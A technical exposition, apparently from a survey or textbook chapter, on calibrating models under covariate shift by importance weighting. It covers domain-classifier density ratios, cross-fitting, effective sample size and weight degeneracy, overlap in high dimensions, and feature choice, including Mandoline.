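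If there are no spare source inputs, cross-fitting lets one use every example for both purposes. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) describes it as evaluating each observation with models trained without that observation. With five folds, one divides the source and target inputs into five parts each, trains a domain classifier on four parts of both, and uses it to weight the source examples in the fifth. After five rounds, every source example has a weight from a classifier that was not trained on it. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses two folds, so the classifier trained on each half of the source data weights the other half. According to *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), cross-fitting reduces overfitting and keeps the estimation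 of the ratio separate from the loss that the ratio weights.

Cross-fitting cannot help a classifier that has too little data to learn from. Afrin and Shihab did not use it because their samples were so small. For each pair of domains, they trained the domain classifier on 24 source texts and 16 target texts, using single words and word pairs as features, and then weighted the same 24 source texts. With so few examples and so many possible features, the weights may largely reflect chance differences in wording.

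### How errors in the classifier grow

When $c$ is near 1, small errors in it can become large errors in the weight. With equal counts, a $c$ of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, 0.99 gives 99, and 0.999 gives 999. A single source example with a weight of 999 counts about as much as 1,000 others whose weights average 1. It is easy to confuse 0.99 with 0.999, because the difference is between one source input in a hundred and one in a thousand. The same mistake is harmless when $c$ is near 0, since 0.01 and 0.001 both give weights close to zero.

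The derivative of $w = c/(1-c)$ with respect to $c$ is $1/(1-c)^2$, which equals $(1+w)^2$. An error of 0.001 in $c$ therefore changes $w$ by about 0.025 when $w$ is 4, but by about 10 when $w$ is 99.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build a guarantee on this relation. They assume equal counts and a limit $U$ that no density ratio exceeds, and they make the estimates respect the same limit. Write $\hat c$ and $\hat w$ for the estimates of $c$ and $w$. Since $w = 1/(1-c) - 1$,

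$$\hat w - w = \frac{\hat c - c}{(1-c)(1-\hat c)}.$$

Both factors in the denominator are at least $1/(1+U)$. Squaring and averaging over the source gives

$$E_{\text{src}}[(\hat w - w)^2] \;\le\; (1+U)^4\; E_{\text{src}}[(\hat c - c)^2].$$

Their bound on the target calibration error is the sum of two terms. One is the weighted squared error on the source examples, with a constant added to each weight. The other is $(1+U)^4$ times the mean squared error of $\hat c$ over the pool.

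This factor is 625 for $U = 4$ and 100 million for $U = 99$. With $U = 99$, a typical error of 0.001 in $\hat c$ permits a mean squared error of 100 in the weights, and a bound of that size is uninformative for a calibration error that cannot exceed 2. The inequality describes the worst case, in which all the errors fall on inputs with the largest ratios, so actual errors will usually be much smaller. It is useful in practice because it identifies the two quantities to control, the largest ratio and the accuracy of the domain classifier's *probabilities*.

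This is why Park and colleagues calibrate the domain classifier with temperature scaling after training it. The scaling leaves the classifier's ranking of inputs unchanged but can reduce the squared error of its probabilities. With equal counts, dividing the classifier's log-odds by a temperature $T_c$ raises every ratio to the power $1/T_c$. If the domain classifier in the example is overconfident and its log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the ratios are squared, from 0.25 and 4 to 0.0625 and 16, and the fitted temperature for the question-answering model rises from 3.02 to 4.71. If the log-odds are half as large as they should be, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the fitted temperature is 1.82. The classifier's AUROC is the same in all three cases.

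Calibration with a single number corrects this overall exaggeration but not errors that differ from input to input. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the estimated weights of the same examples varied greatly across ten runs.

### Tests with known and estimated ratios

Pampari and Ermon tested weighted calibration with both known and estimated density ratios. On their re-mixed photographs, where the ratios were known, weighted temperature scaling did almost as well as fitting on target labels. The weights helped Platt scaling about as much, reducing ECE from 16.3% to 4.0%, compared with 3.7% when fitting on target labels. Weighting changed little for the pair of objects with the mildest shift, from 2:5 to 3:4. ECE went from 0.7% to 0.5% for temperature scaling and from 1.8% to 2.3% for Platt scaling.

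Pampari and Ermon computed these exact weights from the labels. A domain classifier would have had to recognise the object in each photograph to recover them. The result therefore shows that weighting works when the weights are right, but not how well they can be estimated.

They also varied the size of the shift and the number of validation examples. With the source ratio fixed at 8:1, larger shifts widened the performance gap between the unweighted temperature and the one fitted on target labels, while the weighted temperature still performed about as well as the target-fitted one. With very few validation examples, the weighted temperature could be worse than the unweighted one. They add that how much noise in the weights the method can tolerate may depend on the size of the shift.

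For estimated ratios they turned to real changes of domain. The largest test used Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Taking each style in turn as source and as target gives 12 tasks. The domain classifier was a small neural network that used features from the image model, and Pampari and Ermon normalised the weights but did not clip or flatten them. The table gives the average ECE on the target over the 12 tasks:

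| | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Unweighted | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Weighted | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Fitted on target labels | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Tasks where weighting helped | 6 | 11 |
| Tasks where it made no difference | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks where it hurt | 6 | 0 |

For temperature scaling, weighting was no more likely to lower ECE than to raise it. It never lowered ECE by more than 2.1 points, and in the worst case, the shift from product pictures to art, it raised ECE from 3.8% to 8.5%. In five of the 12 tasks, the weighted temperature gave a higher ECE than the unscaled model. A temperature fitted on target labels usually gave a much lower ECE than the one fitted with estimated weights, so a much better temperature usually existed.

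Weighting appears to help Platt scaling far more, but part of the gain comes from a poor unweighted baseline. For many classes, Pampari and Ermon use a version that predicts the label from all the model's class probabilities. With 65 classes, this version has more than 4,000 parameters instead of two, and they fitted it on roughly 700 to 1,300 source images. Without weights, it made calibration worse on average.

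Eight smaller tasks gave similar results. On six tasks with office objects, weighting improved the temperature in three and worsened it in three. The largest improvement was from 13.6% to 3.9%, and the largest deterioration was from 4.5% to 8.1%. Weighting helped on both tasks with handwritten digits, from 15.4% to 10.8% and from 19.6% to 13.0%. Over all 20 tasks, weighted temperature scaling did better on 11 and worse on 9.

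Pampari and Ermon conclude that the method is limited by how well the density ratio can be estimated. This is plausible, but their experiments cannot separate estimation error from other causes, because they tested known ratios on one set of tasks and estimated ratios on another. Between clip art and photographs, the label probabilities may also change, or the overlap assumption may fail.

Meghrazi and Li compared exact and estimated weights on the same data. They used a model that classifies dry beans from 16 measurements and constructed a target domain with more of the beans that the model finds hard. The task was to estimate the model's error rate on the target from weighted source examples, which is closely related to calibration: in the example with easy and hard questions, the weighted error rate determines the temperature. The averages over 80 repetitions were:

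| | Moderate shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate on the target | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Estimate without weights | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| With exact weights | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| With estimated weights | 19.3% | 30.5% |
| With estimated weights after Platt scaling of the domain classifier | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Estimated weights removed more than half of the increase in the error rate, but they were much less accurate than the exact weights. This time covariate shift held by construction and the exact weights worked, so most of the remaining error must come from estimating the ratio.

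In the last row, calibrating the domain classifier made the estimate worse, even though calibration reduced the mean squared error of the weights in all 24 combinations of four calibration methods and six shifts. Meghrazi and Li explain that the estimated error rate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on examples the model got wrong. The mean squared error averages over all examples, so it can fall while that share moves further from its true value.

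A fitted temperature has a similar weakness. In the condition for the best temperature, each weight multiplies the difference between an example's expected and actual logit. A wrong weight therefore matters most for confident mistakes and hardly at all where the difference is near zero. Calibrating the domain classifier is still a sensible default, because the ratio formula assumes correct probabilities. But a lower domain classifier loss does not guarantee a better temperature, so it is worth fitting the temperature with and without calibration. A large difference between the two temperatures would mean the result depends heavily on how one estimates the weights.

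### Estimating the ratio directly

Some methods estimate the weights without a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each source example so that the weighted average of the source features matches the average of the target features. If the features are rich enough, equal averages imply equal distributions. The method produces a list of weights rather than a function of $x$, so it cannot assign weights to new examples and is hard to tune on held-out data.

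*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) presents KLIEP, a method that fits a function $\hat w(x)$ to bring the weighted source distribution as close as possible to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence. KLIEP does this by maximising the average of $\log \hat w(x)$ over target inputs while keeping the average of $\hat w(x)$ over source inputs at 1.

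Least-squares fitting minimises the squared error of the ratio. This seems to require the true ratio, but expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12 E_{\text{src}}[(\hat w - w)^2] = \tfrac12 E_{\text{src}}[\hat w^2] - E_{\text{tgt}}[\hat w] + \text{constant},$$

because $E_{\text{src}}[\hat w\,w] = E_{\text{tgt}}[\hat w]$. Both averages on the right can be computed from unlabelled inputs.

*KMM-CP* (2026) prefers kernel mean matching to a domain classifier, arguing that classifier-based weights are sensitive to the classifier's calibration and vary a lot when overlap is limited. Bickel and colleagues' tests favour the classifier. They trained a spam filter on 1,000 e-mails from various sources and applied it to nine users' inboxes, where domain classifiers and kernel mean matching improved it about equally. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them did no better than using no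 weights. In a second test, they trained a model on pre-1996 papers to tell machine learning from networking, and applied it to later papers. With about 40,000 distinct words as features, the domain classifiers did significantly better than the other methods, and kernel mean matching did far worse than no weights.

These tests measured how well the weighted models ranked e-mails and papers, not whether they were calibrated. They also left out KLIEP and least-squares fitting, so they are weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. The domain classifier has practical advantages, since it needs only standard software, can score new examples, and is easy to tune and cross-fit.

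### Ratios without an upper limit

Park and colleagues' bound requires that the density ratio never exceed some finite $U$, but the ratio can be unbounded even when the domains overlap completely. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single input between 0 and 1. The source is uniform and the target has density $-\log x$, so the ratio is also $-\log x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

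Their solution is to estimate a quantity that does have a limit. They compare the target with a mixture of the two domains instead of with the source alone. If the target makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, this *relative density ratio* is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha},$$

which never exceeds $1/\alpha$. They estimate $\phi$ with a kernel method, cut off values too close to $1/\alpha$, and convert the result back into an ordinary ratio. The cut-off rises with the amount of data, so that in the limit it removes nothing.

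The idea is closely related to a domain classifier. For $\alpha = 1/2$, $\phi(x)$ is exactly twice the $c(x)$ of a balanced pool, and the odds formula converts it back to $w(x)$. The new part is the guarantee. Liu and colleagues note that theory for classifier-based estimates typically assumes a specific form for the ratio, such as the exponential of a linear function. Their guarantee requires only that $\phi$ is smooth in a certain technical sense, with $\iota \ge 1/2$ measuring how smooth, and that the average of $w^m$ over the source is finite for some $m$ above 2.

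Under these assumptions, they prove that with $n$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the root mean squared error of the estimated ratio is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac{4}{m}\right)}.$$

This bound shrinks with more data only if $m$ is above 4, which is a stricter condition than the assumption. In the example with $-\log x$, the average is finite for every $m$, so the exponent can come arbitrarily close to $-\iota/(2\iota+1)$. In the least smooth case, $\iota = 1/2$, this limit is $-1/4$, and halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. If $m$ cannot exceed 8, halving it takes 256 times as much.

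They also prove that kernel regression with these weights learns at nearly the best possible rate, provided there are sufficiently more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. That theorem concerns regression with squared loss and does not cover calibration. The bound on the ratio is more widely useful, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error in the weighted log loss at any temperature is at most

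$$\sqrt{E_{\text{src}}[(\hat w - w)^2]}\;\sqrt{E_{\text{src}}[\ell^2]}.$$

*Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) also extends its error bounds for neural networks trained with the least-squares loss from bounded density ratios to unbounded ones.

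## Effective sample size and weight degeneracy

A weighted fit depends mostly on the examples with large weights, so even with exact density ratios, the fitted temperature varies more from sample to sample than it would in an unweighted fit. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the worst case, called weight degeneracy, a few examples carry almost all the weight, and a thousand labeled examples may determine the temperature no better than a dozen equally weighted ones would.

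### The variance of a weighted mean

Take $n$ independent measurements $Z_i$ that all have variance $\sigma^2$. Their plain mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With fixed weights $w_i$, the variance of the weighted mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i Z_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

A plain mean of $m$ measurements has the same variance if $m$ equals

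$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the effective sample size. The idea goes back to a 1992 technical report by Kong, and Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, estimate that thousands of publications have used it.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of how uneven the weights are. If the weights have mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s$, then $\sum_i w_i^2 = n(\bar w^2 + s^2)$, and so

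$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (s/\bar w)^2}.$$

The ratio $s/\bar w$ is the coefficient of variation. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}} = n$, and a single example with all the weight gives $n_{\text{eff}} = 1$.

In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, the weights of 0.25 and 4 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The effective sample size of the 100 labels is therefore 100/(1 + 1.5²), or about 31. With 31 labels, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.66 is 0.085. The fitted temperature is 3.02, but it falls to 1.9 if the accuracy is one standard error higher and rises to 6.6 if it is one standard error lower. The same calculation for the unweighted fit gives a narrower range, 1.0 to 1.4, but around the wrong temperature.

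### Small shifts in many dimensions

Weights quickly become uneven when the domains differ a little in many features. The simplest model of this has two normal distributions with unit variance in every direction, whose means are a distance $D$ apart. Only the position $x$ along the line between the means affects the density ratio. Measured from the source mean, the ratio is

$$w(x) = \exp\left(Dx - \tfrac12 D^2\right).$$

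For a standard normal $x$, the average of $e^{tx}$ is $e^{t^2/2}$. The average squared weight over the source is therefore

$$E_{\text{src}}[w^2] = e^{-D^2}\,E_{\text{src}}[e^{2Dx}] = e^{-D^2}\,e^{2D^2} = e^{D^2}.$$

Since the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is about $n\,e^{-D^2}$.

If each of $d$ features shifts by $\lambda$ standard deviations, then $D^2 = d\lambda^2$. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Polo and Vicente, 2020) calculates that the fraction of the sample left is then $e^{-d\lambda^2}$. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a single feature leaves 99% of the sample. The same shift in each of 384 features gives $D^2 = 3.84$ and leaves about 21 of 1,000 examples. For 768 features, the formula gives less than one example.

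Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, mention 384, 768 and 1,024 as typical lengths of sentence embeddings and warn that the estimated density ratios can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large.

The effective size of an actual sample cannot be below one. The formula can give a lower value because it averages over the whole source distribution, including inputs so rare that 1,000 examples will probably contain none of them. Without these inputs and their enormous weights, a sample's computed effective size will usually be well above the formula's value. This higher value is misleading because the missing inputs are common in the target. In the 768-feature case, about a third of target inputs lie further along the direction of the shift than the most extreme of 1,000 source examples.

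Features that are irrelevant to the label reduce the effective sample size as much as relevant ones. Polo and Vicente prove that, in the limit of a large sample, adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual sample size. They also trained decision trees with exact weights on a million examples, in a task where the label depended only on the first feature. The error on the target grew as they added more shifted features, and they attribute this mostly to the smaller effective sample size.

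A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, consider two normal distributions with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 10 in the target. The most extreme of $n$ source examples has a weight of order $n^{0.99}$, so a few such points dominate the fit, even though every target input is possible in the source. The average squared weight is infinite whenever the target's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times the source's.

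### What the domain classifier's AUROC implies

In the model with two unit-variance normal distributions, the distance $D$ also determines how well a domain classifier can do. Draw one input from each domain and subtract the source position from the target position. The difference is normal with mean $D$ and variance 2. The ideal classifier ranks the pair correctly when the difference is positive, so

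$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(D/\sqrt2\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Distance $D$ | AUROC of the ideal domain classifier | Fraction of the sample left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 78% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 10.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.8% |
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.01% |

If a domain classifier has an AUROC of 0.95, 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of only about five, although the same AUROC would be excellent for most classification tasks. Even when the two domains are heavily overlapping bell curves, with unit variance and centres at −0.5 and +0.5, weighting reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds.

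Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so the table is only a rough guide. The exponential decline doesn't depend on normality, because the average squared weight is the product of the single-feature averages whenever the features are independent in both domains. Correlation between features matters more, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the effective sample size. If all 384 features always took the same value, they would amount to a single feature with a shift of 0.1, and the effective sample size would barely fall. But a small shift in a direction in which the source hardly varies can reduce it greatly.

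The relation between AUROC and the fraction of the sample left also changes. The easy and hard questions give an ideal AUROC of 0.80, for which the Gaussian model predicts that 24% of the sample is left, not far from the actual 31%. But the model can be badly wrong. Suppose that tax questions make up one in 1,000 source questions and one in ten target questions, with the domains otherwise alike. A tax question then has a weight of 100 and any other question a weight of 0.9. The ideal AUROC is only 0.55, because most questions give no clue to their domain. The Gaussian model predicts that 97% of the sample is left, but the true figure is 9%.

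### How large a sample is enough

Cortes and colleagues connect the spread of the weights to the error of a weighted loss. They assume that the weights are known exactly and that the loss $\ell$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $R$ for the average loss in the target. Because $\ell^2$ is at most 1,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{src}}(w\,\ell) = E_{\text{src}}[w^2\ell^2] - R^2 \;\le\; E_{\text{src}}[w^2] - R^2.$$

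The variance of the average over $n$ examples is therefore at most $E_{\text{src}}[w^2]/n$, which is one divided by the large-sample effective sample size. A version of this bound that uses higher moments of the weights has also been proved, and it can be tighter when the target loss is small.

With 1,000 examples and 384 slightly shifted features, the bound allows the weighted Brier score a standard deviation of up to 0.22. Predicting 50% for every answer scores 0.25, so this guarantee is practically useless. A better proof cannot remove the dependence on the squared weights, because Cortes and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, errors of about $\sqrt{(E_{\text{src}}[w^2]-1)/4n}$ occur with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

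Pampari and Ermon apply the bound to the weighted calibration loss. The bound applies directly to the Brier score, but log loss has no upper limit, so one would first have to cap and rescale it.

This bound depends on the average squared weight, so the largest possible weight can be infinite without doing harm. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two unit-variance normal distributions with means 0.05 apart. Their density ratio has no upper limit, yet by the Gaussian formula, weighting would reduce the effective sample size by only 0.25%, because the huge weights belong to inputs that almost never occur in either domain.

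Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, reach a different threshold, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source:

$$L = \sum_x p_{\text{tgt}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(x)}{p_{\text{src}}(x)} = E_{\text{tgt}}[\log w].$$

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over *target* inputs. They prove that if $n = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, the average absolute error of the weighted loss is at most

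$$\sqrt{E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell^2]}\;\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{\text{tgt}}\left(\log w > L + t/2\right)}\right).$$

Conversely, if $n = e^{L-t}$, even the weighted average of the constant 1 will probably be far from 1, provided that $t$ is large compared with the typical variation of $\log w$. A similar theorem holds for averages divided by the sum of the weights, as in the weighted log loss. When $\log w$ varies little around its mean, roughly $e^L$ examples are therefore necessary and sufficient, so the required number grows exponentially with the divergence.

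For the two normal distributions, $L = D^2/2$, so the threshold is $e^{D^2/2}$. In 768 dimensions this is 47 examples, whereas the effective-size formula reaches one at 2,165. The threshold of 47 is too low because $\log w$ has a standard deviation of $D$, or 2.8, under the target distribution. Adding one standard deviation to $L$ raises the threshold to about 740. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that the results of Chatterjee and Diaconis are more precise than the single threshold $e^L$ in their abstract.

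The two criteria can give very different sample sizes. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to 100 tosses of a coin that is fair in the source and has a 70% chance of heads in the target. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples based on the divergence, but 2.8 million based on the variance. They conclude that the variance-based sample size is often far larger than good performance requires. A low effective size is therefore a strong sign of noise, but it does not prove that the weighted estimate is wrong.

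### What the statistic leaves out

The effective sample size depends only on the weights. Its derivation treats them as fixed numbers unrelated to the measurements, but importance weights and losses both depend on the input. Elvira and colleagues object that the same weights may work well for estimating one average and very badly for another. If the model in the example got all the hard questions right and 90% of the easy ones, the 100 weighted source labels would estimate its target accuracy as precisely as about 320 target labels. The formula would still give 31, and it can never give more than $n$.

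The formula can also overstate the effective sample size. It always did so when Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution from samples of another with the same variance, and the overstatement grew as the two distributions moved apart. In the limit of a large sample, the correct effective size for this task is the formula's value divided by $1 + D^2$. At $D = 1$, that is 18% of the actual sample size, whereas the formula gives 37%.

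For the temperature, one can estimate the noise directly. Let $g_i$ be the difference between the expected and the actual logit of the correct answer to question $i$, and $v_i$ the variance of the question's logits under the rescaled probabilities. The usual robust standard error of $1/T$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, g_i^2}}{\sum_i w_i\, v_i}.$$

Unlike the effective sample size, this accounts for whether the heavily weighted examples are the ones the model got badly wrong. In the original example, it gives 0.20 around a value of 0.33, close to the 0.19 expected from 31 target labels. Repeatedly resampling the source examples with replacement and refitting the temperature is a similar check. Both methods assume the weights are correct.

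None of these calculations can reveal that part of the target has no source examples. With 1,000 source questions, there is a 37% chance that none is about tax. All the weights are then equal and the effective size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the fit has no data on a tenth of the target. A sample with one tax question represents the target better, but its effective size is only 93.

Inaccurate weights can also produce a high effective sample size. The inaccurate weights of 0.75 and 2 for easy and hard questions give an effective size of 80 instead of 31, but they lead to a temperature of 1.58 when the correct value is 3.02. Strong regularisation of the domain classifier raises the effective size by pushing the classifier's outputs towards a constant, and clipping the largest weights raises it by making the weights more equal. In the extreme case, every weight is 1, the effective size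 is $n$, and the method is ordinary temperature scaling. Clipping can be a sensible way to reduce noise, but the resulting rise in effective size is not evidence that the weights are right. If a classifier separates the domains perfectly and the effective size is still high, there is reason to suspect the weights. This combination also occurs in experiments on text.

### What to report beside it

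Three further figures cover some of these gaps. One is the *largest weight share*, the largest weight divided by the sum of all weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose its average over repeated samples as a diagnostic, with 1% as a possible threshold. They prove that variance estimates from the sample can suggest that the sample is large enough when it is not. In the coin example, such an estimate stayed misleadingly small at sample sizes up to a million, while the largest share correctly indicated that small samples were insufficient. In the sample with a single tax question, the largest share is 10%, so one label decides the result for a tenth of the target.

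Like the effective sample size, the largest share of the total weight can fail to show that the sample is missing important examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which half of the target's probability falls on one of $N$ inputs that are equally common in the source. Until the sample includes that input, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny. The average weight before normalisation would still reveal the problem, because it is 0.5 instead of 1.

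The domain classifier's AUROC on held-out inputs shows whether nearly equal weights are plausible. The AUROC should come from the classifier's scores before any clipping. An AUROC of 0.95 with an effective sample size of 900 out of 1,000 suggests that regularisation or clipping has flattened the weights. A low AUROC is less informative, as the tax questions show.

The most direct check for missing regions is the share of target inputs that are far from every labelled source example. An input is far if the distance from its embedding to the nearest labelled source embedding exceeds a threshold, set so that only 5% of held-out source inputs exceed it. If 6% of target inputs exceed it, coverage looks adequate. If 40% do, the temperature rests on source examples unlike a large part of the target, regardless of the effective sample size. In the sample without tax questions, this share can show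 the gap that the other two figures do not show, provided that the embedding places tax questions away from the rest.

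## Choosing the features on which the ratio is estimated

A domain classifier compares the two domains only through the features it receives, so the choice of features determines which differences the weights can correct. Rich features make it more plausible that inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains, but they also let the classifier separate the domains, which then no longer overlap. Coarse features restore the overlap but may leave out factors that affect the model's accuracy.

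### What the features have to preserve

Let $z$ be the features of input $x$. The density ratio on the features, $v(z) = p_{\text{tgt}}(z)/p_{\text{src}}(z)$, is the average of the full ratio $w(x)$ over the source inputs that share those features. Averaging makes the weights more equal, which raises the effective sample size, but it can introduce a bias. If covariate shift and overlap hold on the full input, the bias is

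$$E_{\text{tgt}}[\ell] - E_{\text{src}}[\,v(z)\,\ell\,] = E_{\text{src}}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{src}}(w(x), \ell \mid z)\bigr].$$

The covariance is zero if the features determine the full ratio, or if the rest of the input does not affect the loss once the features are known. The features therefore need to include only the properties of the input that are more common in one domain than the other and also affect the loss.

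The example with 80 easy and 20 hard source questions shows both mistakes. The table adds two features to the example. One is a flag that marks each question as hard or easy and is right 80% of the time. The other is a greeting that appears in 5% of source questions and in every target question, regardless of difficulty.

| Features | Weights | Effective size of 100 labels | Temperature in a large sample |
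|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to difficulty | 1 | 100 | 1.21 |
| Flag that is right 80% of the time | 0.47 and 2.13 | 63 | 1.49 |
| Difficulty | 0.25 and 4 | 31 | 3.02 |
| Difficulty and greeting | 0, 5 and 80 | 1.5 | 3.02 |

If the features are unrelated to difficulty, the method reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. The flag seems fairly accurate, but it moves the temperature only a small part of the way toward the correct value, because half of the source questions it marks as hard are easy. Adding the greeting as a feature doesn't change the correct temperature in theory, but in practice about five of the 100 labels would determine the estimate.

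### Overlap with many features

The same conflict is well known in causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people who were not assigned at random. They have to assume that treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, and that people with any given characteristics occur in both groups. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more characteristics usually makes the first assumption more plausible, but makes the second less plausible because treatment becomes easier to predict.

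D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how demanding the second assumption becomes. They study *strict overlap*, which for a balanced pool of source and target inputs means that the ideal domain classifier's output $c(x)$ always lies between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, every density ratio is between 1/9 and 9. They prove that the average difference between the source and target means, taken over $d$ features, is then at most

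$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, $\lambda = 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations for one feature, 0.27 for 100 features and just under 0.1 for 768. Weighting source examples requires only an upper limit on the ratio, but this hardly helps. If no ratio exceeds 9, the same argument gives a limit of 0.10 for 768 features.

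As the number of features $d$ grows, strict overlap thus forces the domains to have nearly equal feature means on average, unless $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $d$. That happens if almost all the variation lies in a few directions. The features in sentence embeddings are correlated, so their limit is looser than the one for independent features, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine it.

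D'Amour and colleagues also show that, under strict overlap, no domain classifier can have accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a classifier is right on 97% of a balanced held-out pool, some inputs must therefore be at least 32 times as common in one domain as in the other. Another of their results limits how much trimming (discarding inputs where overlap is poor) can help. If the ideal classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the pool has a $c(x)$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Trimming to that range would discard at least 90%, and the temperature would be valid only for the part of the target that remains.

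Weighting does not require strict overlap. Two normal distributions with slightly different means violate it, yet the effective sample size after weighting stays close to the full sample size. But the argument explains why D'Amour and colleagues recommend changing the features instead of the sample, by removing information about group membership that a fair comparison does not need.

### Options for text

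Word counts give tens of thousands of features, many of which reveal the domain through names, greetings or standard phrases. But a person can read the classifier's largest coefficients and delete words that should not matter. Word counts capture difficulty poorly, because an easy question and a hard one can use almost the same words.

**Sentence embeddings** have fewer dimensions and represent meaning better, so two questions on the same topic get similar vectors even if they share few words. But embedding networks are usually trained to capture similarity of meaning, so their vectors may not encode how hard a question is for a particular model. Small shifts across several hundred dimensions can also leave a very small effective sample size, as in the Gaussian calculation.

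**The model's own hidden states**, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer, have a theoretical advantage over features from another network. The logits are a function of the last hidden state, so if the domain classifier uses that state, only the label probabilities given the state have to be the same in both domains. Inputs with the same features from another network can have different logits, so the distribution of logits given those features must also be the same in both domains. A drawback is that hidden states in large language models often have thousands of dimensions and also encode style and format.

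A few chosen attributes, such as length, topic or estimated difficulty, help preserve overlap between the domains and are easy to inspect. Testing them requires no target labels. An attribute is worth including if its distribution differs between the domains and if accuracy varies with its value among source examples with the same confidence. In the example, difficulty meets both conditions, but the greeting meets only the first and should be left out.

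This suggests a way to compress many features into one. Causal researchers use a *prognostic score*, which summarizes everything in the characteristics that is relevant to the outcome. Here, a second model, trained on separate labelled source examples, would produce a similar score by predicting whether the first model's answer is right. In the example, the score would be 0.9 for easy questions and 0.6 for hard ones, and a domain classifier using only that score would recover the weights 0.25 and 4. The score would miss anything that affects accuracy but is too rare in the source for the second model to learn.

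At the extreme, the ratio can be estimated on the confidence score alone. This is easy because the score has one dimension, but the questions in the example all have a confidence of 0.88, so they would all get a weight of 1.

Weights based on the score can also fail when the scores do change. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that covariate shift often changes the scale of a model's confidence but largely preserves its order. Suppose the model is well calibrated on the source at every score, but its logits are twice as large on target inputs that it answers equally well. The target then needs a temperature of 2. Weights based on the score would still give 1, because that is the right temperature for the source answers at every score. Replacing the score with its rank within each domain would not help, because ranks have the same distribution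 in both domains and every weight would be 1.

### Mandoline: ratios on user-defined slices

In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), the user chooses the attributes by writing *slicing functions*, which are yes-or-no rules such as "the text contains the word *not*". Mandoline then estimates the density ratio on the outputs of these rules. The user can also state how reliable each rule is. If the user doesn't, the weights are essentially those of a logistic-regression domain classifier trained on those outputs.

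Mandoline's analysis sorts the properties of an input into four groups: relevant properties that shift and that the slices cover, relevant ones that shift but that the user missed, irrelevant ones that shift, and ones that do not shift. Weighting on the first two groups is enough. The error bound has one term for the missed properties, which does not shrink with more data, one for misjudging how reliable the slices are, and one that grows with the largest weight and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. In a simulation with an irrelevant feature, the ordinary domain classifier's error eventually exceeded the original difference between the domains, while Mandoline's relative error was 0.01.

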